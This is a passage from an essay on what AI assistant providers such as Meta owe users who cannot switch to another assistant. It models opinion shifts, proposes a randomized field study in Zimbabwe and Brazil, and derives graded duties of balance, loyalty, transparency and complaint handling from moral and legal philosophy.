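The shift per conversation matters most. It has the widest range in the table, and its true value for an ordinary assistant may be zero, in which case the other quantities make no difference. It is also the quantity Meta controls most directly. If Meta told its assistant to argue for one side and the shift rose to the 9.4 points measured in Britain, the high estimate would rise from 0.34 to about 1.3 points.

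The formula probably understates the difference between captive users and everyone else. Some of the British participants' opinions may have drifted back because they heard opposing arguments during the month, in which case r already includes some correction by other sources. A person with fewer sources might keep more of the shift.

The formula also counts one conversation per person, although someone may use her only assistant every day. Suppose that each conversation adds the same shift and that a fraction w of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. Over time, the shift just after a conversation approaches

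d × (1 + w + w² + …) = d / (1 − w)

If each conversation shifts a person's opinion by 2.5 points and 42% of that shift survives a month, one conversation a month eventually produces a total shift of about 4.3 points. With one a week, about 82% of the shift survives until the next conversation, and the total approaches 14 points. These figures may be far too high, because people who have heard an argument ten times are unlikely to move as far on the eleventh. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

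Repetition could matter more for general values than for opinions on a single policy. Few people ask about the same election every week, but a general lean, for example towards personal choice over family duty, could turn up in advice about marriage, work, school and elderly parents.

### A direct test with captive users

A study of captive users would have to find them in person, because online panels miss people who can only open WhatsApp. Interviewers could visit homes in areas where WhatsApp-only bundles are common and ask people, in the language they use at home, for their opinions on several contested questions. The researchers would then randomly assign half the participants to an assistant that gives its usual replies and half to a version of the same model that sets out the main views on those questions. Within each half, some randomly chosen participants would also receive enough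 unrestricted mobile data to consult other sources.

| | No other source added | General data added |
|---|---|---|
| Usual replies | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Replies with the main views | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If Y is a group's average opinion at the end, then Y₁ − Y₃ is the effect of the lean on captive users. The effect of having no alternative is

(Y₁ − Y₃) − (Y₂ − Y₄)

A positive result would mean that the assistant's lean moved people further when they had nowhere else to look. Groups 2 and 4 would also show whether people use general data to check what an assistant has told them. Chen and Yang's results suggest many would not, so the researchers might need to encourage some of them to check.

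The study would need about 12,500 people, or 3,100 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference between the two effects, if opinions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could cut that number by about half, but detecting a one-point difference would require more than six times as many people.

The study should also last at least a year. Interviewers could return after one, six and twelve months and ask what people thought and what they had done, such as whether a family had asked for the full roora. With participants' permission, the researchers could count how often participants raised contested questions and use that figure in the estimate instead of the guess for q.

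Such a study would be difficult in Zimbabwe because Meta's terms bar researchers from offering their own general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp there. They would need Meta's cooperation or would have to pay for data that works on only one website. The study would be easier in Brazil, where Meta has to allow other assistants, but at 6.25 cents a message, five replies a day would cost about $114 per participant per year.

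The researchers would also have to protect participants from harm. Both versions of the assistant should give the same accurate information about health and the law, and differ only on questions of value. Participants would need a quick way to delete their conversations, in case a relative looks through their phone.

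## What a provider owes because users cannot leave

Nobody has measured how much an assistant changes the beliefs of users who have no alternative to it, so companies have to decide how to treat these users without that evidence. Even good measurements would not settle whether a company owes them more than it owes other users, because that is a moral question. Medicine offers a simpler case to test it on.

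Suppose a village has one doctor, and the next is a day away by bus. A woman asks for the contraceptive injection, which the doctor's religion forbids. Medical codes commonly let doctors decline on grounds of conscience if the patient can see a colleague. In a city, seeing another doctor might take her an hour. From the village, it would cost her a day's earnings and a fare she may not have. A city doctor with the same training and beliefs could decline, but most people would probably expect the village doctor to give her the injection or help her get it some other way, because she can't easily go elsewhere.

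A company can object that it never took a doctor's oath and that its assistant is free. Whether the comparison with the village doctor still holds depends on why the doctor has the extra duty. There are at least four explanations, and they support different duties.

### Duties that come from dependence

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in his 1985 book *Protecting the Vulnerable* that we have special responsibilities towards people whose interests depend on what we do. His argument can be applied to an assistant.

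1. A person or company has a special responsibility to protect others to the extent that their interests depend on its choices.
2. A captive user's interests depend more on her assistant's provider than those of someone who can ask elsewhere.
3. The provider therefore has a greater responsibility towards the captive user.

The usual objection to the first premise is that special duties come from promises and contracts. Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, replied that a person's vulnerability creates the duty, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. If he is right, Meta cannot escape the duty by promising nothing in its terms of service.

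The second premise holds only for some subjects. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on Goodin's book, describes vulnerability as a relation with four parts: A is vulnerable to B because of C with respect to D. For example, the woman in Harare (A) is vulnerable to Meta (B) because her data package covers only WhatsApp (C), and Meta can decide what its assistant tells her about the injection (D). The trader can learn the price of tomatoes by walking through the market, so she is hardly vulnerable to Meta on that subject.

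The essay also distinguishes people already under threat, such as a child struggling in a lake, from people who could come to harm, such as a child walking beside it. By this reasoning, a provider's responsibility is greatest when a user asks about a feverish child at midnight, and much smaller when she asks for a poem.

### Power that nobody checks

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On his account, a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in her choices. A sole provider can change what its assistant tells the Zimbabwean mother about roora whenever it likes. She would therefore be subject to its power even if every answer so far had been fair.

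This argument works only if changing an assistant's answers counts as interfering in her choices. Pettit treats manipulation as a kind of interference, so a hidden slant would probably count, but a merely unhelpful answer would not. *Freedom as non-domination and antitrust policies* objects more broadly that it is unclear whether monopolies dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. The objection is convincing for a company that sells all the salt in a country at one public price, since it has little power over any particular customer. An assistant is closer to the slave's master, because it can give each user a different answer in private.

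The village doctor's patients may be afraid to report a mistake because they will need her again next month. A medical board with the power to investigate her would reduce that fear, even if the village still had only one doctor. Pettit's argument therefore supports checks on the provider, such as published rules and outside review, more directly than it supports any particular answer about roora.

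### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people respond in two main ways when a service gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A restaurant owner notices when customers stop coming, but a provider whose users can't leave has to learn from complaints and has less reason to act on them.

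Hirschman's theory describes how organisations behave. It implies a duty only if we also assume that people who depend on a service should have some way to get its faults corrected. If they can't do that by leaving, the provider owes them an effective way to complain.

Letting only some people leave can make things worse for the rest. Washington Monthly recounts Hirschman's warning that a "lazy monopoly" may be glad to see its most troublesome critics go. Its example is private schools, which attracted parents who would otherwise have pressed public schools to improve. In Zimbabwe, the journalists and students best able to expose a bad answer are likely to have general data and another assistant. If they stop using Meta AI, Meta may hear little from those who remain, particularly anyone who would complain in Shona.

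### Loyalty to people who confide in you

Doctors and lawyers learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against the clients. The law calls someone who owes such duties of loyalty and care a fiduciary. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending the idea to online companies that hold sensitive information about their users. His blog post *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkinization, 2015) compares these companies with professionals, whose clients depend on them and cannot easily monitor their work.

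Balkin (2014) wrote in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* that a company's status as an information fiduciary should depend on the kind of service it offers, the trust it invites and the dependence it creates, not on its size or market share. A provider with many competitors could therefore also owe its users loyalty. Having no competitors strengthens this duty by making users more dependent, but does not create it.

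Balkin's proposal concerns what a company does with personal information. If the woman in Harare confides that she is afraid of becoming pregnant, Meta should not use this against her interests. Extending this duty to the advice itself requires another premise, that someone who gives personal advice should not secretly use it to serve their own interests. The premise is plausible for a village doctor who also owns the only pharmacy. Her patients would rightly object if she recommended her own tonic when a cheaper medicine worked as well.

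*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, by the law professors Khan and Pozen, challenges Balkin's theory. Announcing the essay on Balkin's blog, David Pozen warned that the idea could encourage complacency about platforms' power and make people give up on stronger regulation (Balkinization, 2019). This is a serious concern for captive users, who still couldn't leave if Meta AI became perfectly loyal. But a duty of loyalty need not replace competition law, and it would protect people during the years that a competition case can take.

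### Can an offer that helps people wrong them?

Defenders of free access can object to all four arguments, because a company that could have stayed away seems to do nothing wrong by offering some help. Philosophers call this the *nonworseness claim*. Alan Wertheimer stated it in his work on exploitation but rejected it. The claim has four steps when applied to an assistant.

1. A company may choose not to offer an assistant in Zimbabwe.
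2. A user who accepts a one-sided assistant is better off than she would be with none, and nobody else is harmed.
3. An offer that helps the user and harms nobody cannot be morally worse than making no offer.
4. Offering a one-sided assistant therefore cannot be seriously wrong.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defended a similar argument about sweatshops and price gouging. He thought it unfair to place extra burdens on someone already doing more than morality requires. The doctor who came to the village would have duties that thousands of doctors who stayed in the city do not have.

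The second step is often false for assistants. Wrong advice can do harm, and a mother's decision about roora affects her daughter, who never asked the assistant anything. People who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp also had an alternative until Meta removed it.

Another reply compares the offer with a fair one instead of with nothing. Suppose a one-sided assistant makes a user's life 6 points better than having no assistant, and a fair one would make it 8 points better. She gains 6 points from the one-sided assistant, but that is 2 fewer than fair terms would have given her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the nonworseness claim, and many think that an exploited person can gain from a deal and still get less than she should.

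Deciding what is fair is harder. The encyclopedia describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9% of the sale's benefit, yet the seller seems to be taking unfair advantage of her. Similarly, a provider can offer users an immensely valuable assistant on unfair terms.

Wertheimer judged a deal's fairness against the price that people would agree on in a competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. Users who had a choice and knew the facts would probably avoid an assistant that secretly favoured its owner's advertisers. But they might not find one free of the religious and cultural gaps that researchers have measured, because competing models share many of them. The test is therefore easier to apply to self-serving advice than to a leaning that a model picked up from its training text.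 Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* reports that the philosopher Ruth Sample found the market standard too conservative. Sample thought that a fair deal should leave people able to meet their basic needs. That standard supports giving good answers about medicine but offers little guidance on roora.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, rejects the third step because an action that leads to a better outcome can still be wrong. His example is an employer who pays a desperate worker too little to live on, though the business could easily afford more. The worker is better off with the job than without it, but the employer may still be treating him wrongly. If any outside interference would make the employer withdraw the job, others may have good reason not to interfere. A provider can likewise owe its users something that a government would be unwise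 to enforce.

The company could also defend itself by pointing to its users' consent. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people give valid consent in many standard cases of exploitation, and that this may make those deals permissible. The hiker knows the price of the water, but someone who asks a slanted assistant about an election doesn't know what the answer left out, so she can't consent to the omission. Telling her about the slant would strengthen the company's defence, but she would still have no other source.

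The critics' arguments have limits too. The philosopher Richard Arneson pointed out that someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry person benefits from that person's vulnerability but does nothing wrong if the terms are fair. So a company may make money from captive users if it treats them fairly. It may also leave, as the village doctor may retire, but both should give people time to prepare.

Whether a government can safely enforce a duty depends on what the provider gains by staying. If serving a user is worth g to the company and the duty costs c, it has a financial reason to stay as long as

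g − c > 0

The encyclopedia describes a rescuer with no competitors. If forbidden to charge an exorbitant price, the rescuer may still do the job for a reasonable one, whereas a business in a highly competitive market has no spare profit to give up. A duty to give longer answers might drive away an operator that pays for every text message, but it would be unlikely to drive away Meta.

### Seven duties for a behavioural specification

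Together, the arguments support seven duties that a developer could write down.

| Duty | What the developer would write | Main source of support |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse less | Explain whatever is safe to explain, even when declining part of a request | Goodin |
| Include the other side | Give the main opposing view and its reasons in the same reply | Goodin |
| Make sources usable without a link | Quote the sentence that matters, with its author and date | Goodin |
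| Be loyal to the user | Keep the provider's commercial and political interests out of advice | Balkin |
| Publish the rules | Make them readable inside the app, in users' languages | Pettit |
| Announce changes | Tell users before changing how the assistant treats a contested subject | Pettit |
| Answer complaints | Let users report a reply in their own language and learn the outcome | Hirschman |

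The assistant can follow the instructions about answers, sources and loyalty, but staff have to publish rules, announce changes and deal with complaints. The company would need to commit to doing those things alongside the specification.

Some users will not want the opposing view. A mother who has decided to insist on roora may find the objections tiresome, but she can skip them more easily than she could find them if the assistant left them out. The duty applies to disagreements about values, not to false rumours such as the one about infertility.

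Loyalty to the user matters even in questions that look practical. Suppose the trader asks Meta AI whether to spend her last 50 cents on WhatsApp data or on a small browsing bundle. A loyal reply would mention that the browsing bundle might let her open another assistant's website, although Meta would prefer her to stay on WhatsApp. When users have only one assistant, loyalty also requires it to keep its owner's politics out of its answers, for much the same reason that broadcasting law has barred some stations from voicing their own opinions in their programmes.

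Publishing the rules would add little to a user's data costs. A plain-text summary of 1,000 words takes less than ten kilobytes, a tiny part of even Econet's smallest daily package. Translating and checking the text would cost the company more, especially in languages that few of its staff can read.

A provider can't easily tell which users are captive. A mobile operator could reveal who buys only WhatsApp bundles, but this would give Meta information about people's finances. It would be simpler to apply the duties to everyone who uses an assistant in a place where many people may have no alternative. Users who have a choice would lose little by seeing an extra sentence.

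### When the duties conflict

Refusing less can conflict with safety. Let b be the benefit of an answer to an honest user, m the share of people asking who would misuse it, and h the harm each of them would do with it. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − m) × b > m × h

Suppose one person in 1,000 would misuse an answer about a medicine, causing 5,000 units of harm. If honest users can easily find the information elsewhere, the answer may be worth only 1 unit to each of them. The expected benefit per person asking is about 1 unit and the expected harm is 5, so the assistant should refuse. If honest users have no other source, the answer might be worth 10 units to each of them, so the assistant should give it.

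But a would-be poisoner with only one assistant has no other source either, so the answer may also increase the harm that person can do. If h doubles to 10,000, benefit and harm are about equal. The lack of alternatives is therefore a good reason to answer more questions about contraception, children's doses and tenants' rights, which few people could misuse, but not to relax the rules on weapons, where h can be enormous. An assistant that refuses can still say what to do in an emergency and who might help.

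Advance notice can conflict with fixing a dangerous mistake quickly. If an assistant is telling users the wrong dose of a malaria drug, the developer should correct the error at once and notify them afterwards. Frequent notices would also use up people's data and teach them to ignore notices, so the developer could reserve notices for changes that affect contested subjects or remove a kind of help.

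People reviewing a complaint need to see what the assistant said, but a saved copy could expose a woman whose husband reads her phone. She should be able to report a reply, delete it from her phone and learn the outcome later without the original question reappearing on the screen. Publishing the assistant's rules is also risky, because detailed descriptions of safety filters could help people get around them. A developer can keep those details private while publishing how the assistant treats religion or elections.

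The hardest conflict is with local law. A government might allow an assistant only if it leaves out criticism of the president. The provider could tell users that the law prevents it from answering fully, so that they know something is missing. If the government forbids that too, the provider has to either hide the censorship or leave the country, and leaving would also deprive people of accurate answers on unrelated subjects such as illness. The nonworseness claim is somewhat persuasive here, because the provider did not choose the restriction and may be unable to offer a fair version, but the provider still should not present a censored answer as complete.

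### How duties grow as leaving gets harder

Under Goodin's principle, responsibility is a matter of degree, so a provider should have greater duties to users who have fewer alternatives. Four situations cover most of the range from many alternatives to none.

Users have an open choice when they have compared several assistants and picked one. A student in Berlin who finds Meta AI already in WhatsApp has a default assistant, but can easily switch because the student's mobile data works with any app. Switching is costly for a Brazilian who can open ChatGPT only until her monthly data runs out. The trader in Harare has only one assistant if she can afford only a WhatsApp bundle.

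| Duty | Open choice | Default, easy exit | Default, costly exit | Sole assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse less | May avoid whole subjects if it says so | May decline and name another source | Answers unless doing so is unsafe | Answers unless unsafe, and always gives the safe part |
| Include the other side | May take an announced point of view | Balanced unless the user asks otherwise | Main opposing view in the reply | Main opposing view in the reply, with its reasons |
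| Make sources usable | Links are enough | Links are enough | Quotes the key sentence | Quotes the key sentence, with author and date |
| Be loyal | Labels advertising and its owner's interests | Keeps both out of advice | Keeps both out of advice | Keeps both out, and outsiders test this |
| Publish the rules | On its website | On its website | Inside the app | Inside the app, in the languages users speak |
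| Announce changes | On its website | On its website | Inside the app | Inside the app, in advance where safe |
| Answer complaints | Feedback button | Feedback button | Reply from the company | Reply from the company, and appeal to an outside body |

Accuracy about health and law is not in the table because every provider owes it. An openly partisan assistant is acceptable in the first situation, just as a socialist bookshop is acceptable in a city full of bookshops. It is less acceptable when a phone maker installs it on every phone, because its users did not choose the party it supports.

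The table simplifies people's circumstances. A Brazilian may be able to leave easily at the beginning of the month but not in the last week, and the trader may have a good second source on farming but none on tenancy law. Where a provider can't tell these situations apart, it should follow the stricter column for duties that take little effort, such as quoting a source. It could reserve more demanding ones, such as appeals to an outside body, for places where many people depend on it.

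Marciniak (2026) provides a check on this grading in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, arguing that private power over AI threatens human rights most when four conditions coincide: people need the service, they can't easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A single company often can't make data cheaper, but it can always publish its rules and accept outside review. Both steps would reduce the danger to the trader even if she still had only one assistant.

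### Who should do what

Several organisations determine what the trader can ask and what answer she gets. Goodin's idea of a special ability to help gives a way to divide responsibility among them. *The Vulnerability Principle* gives the example of a passenger who stops breathing on a plane. A nurse on board has a stronger duty to attempt resuscitation than a philosopher who doesn't know how. Similarly, each organisation should be responsible for what it can control, and none should use the others' failures as an excuse.

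The developer controls the specification and the training, so it should write the rules about refusals, opposing views and sources, and test them in the languages people use. It should also set conditions for businesses that resell its model. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop an operator from turning off balanced answers if their model is the only assistant on the operator's cheap package.

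The platform decides which assistants people can reach inside an app and what instructions to add to its own assistant. It can also put the rules, notices and complaint button where users will see them. Meta is both developer and platform on WhatsApp, so it can't blame another company for a slanted answer there. Because it chose to exclude rival assistants, it has a stronger responsibility than a company that is alone in a market by chance. Competition law similarly gives dominant companies a special responsibility.

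Mobile operators decide what a cheap package includes. Econet can't change Meta AI's answers, but it could make a few health and legal aid sites free so users could open some of the assistant's sources. It could also sell very small amounts of general data at a fair price. An operator that sells its own chatbot, as Africell does, also takes on the platform's duties.

Governments can make rules for providers or reduce people's dependence on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Allen Wood called these approaches interference and redistribution, and warned that forbidding an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable person worse off. Banning WhatsApp bundles would be interference and could cut some people off. Paying for a small allowance of general data would be redistribution, and would help people use other sources without giving officials control over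 any assistant's answers. A government could also fund an independent body to hear complaints.

Donors have the most influence before they release the money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that no major funder of important AI systems in the global South makes independent evaluation a condition of its support. Evaluations also need to be published. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm, and found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it was never published. A donor that pays for a health or school assistant could require a published evaluation in the users' languages, and set aside money to switch suppliers if the assistant fails the evaluation.
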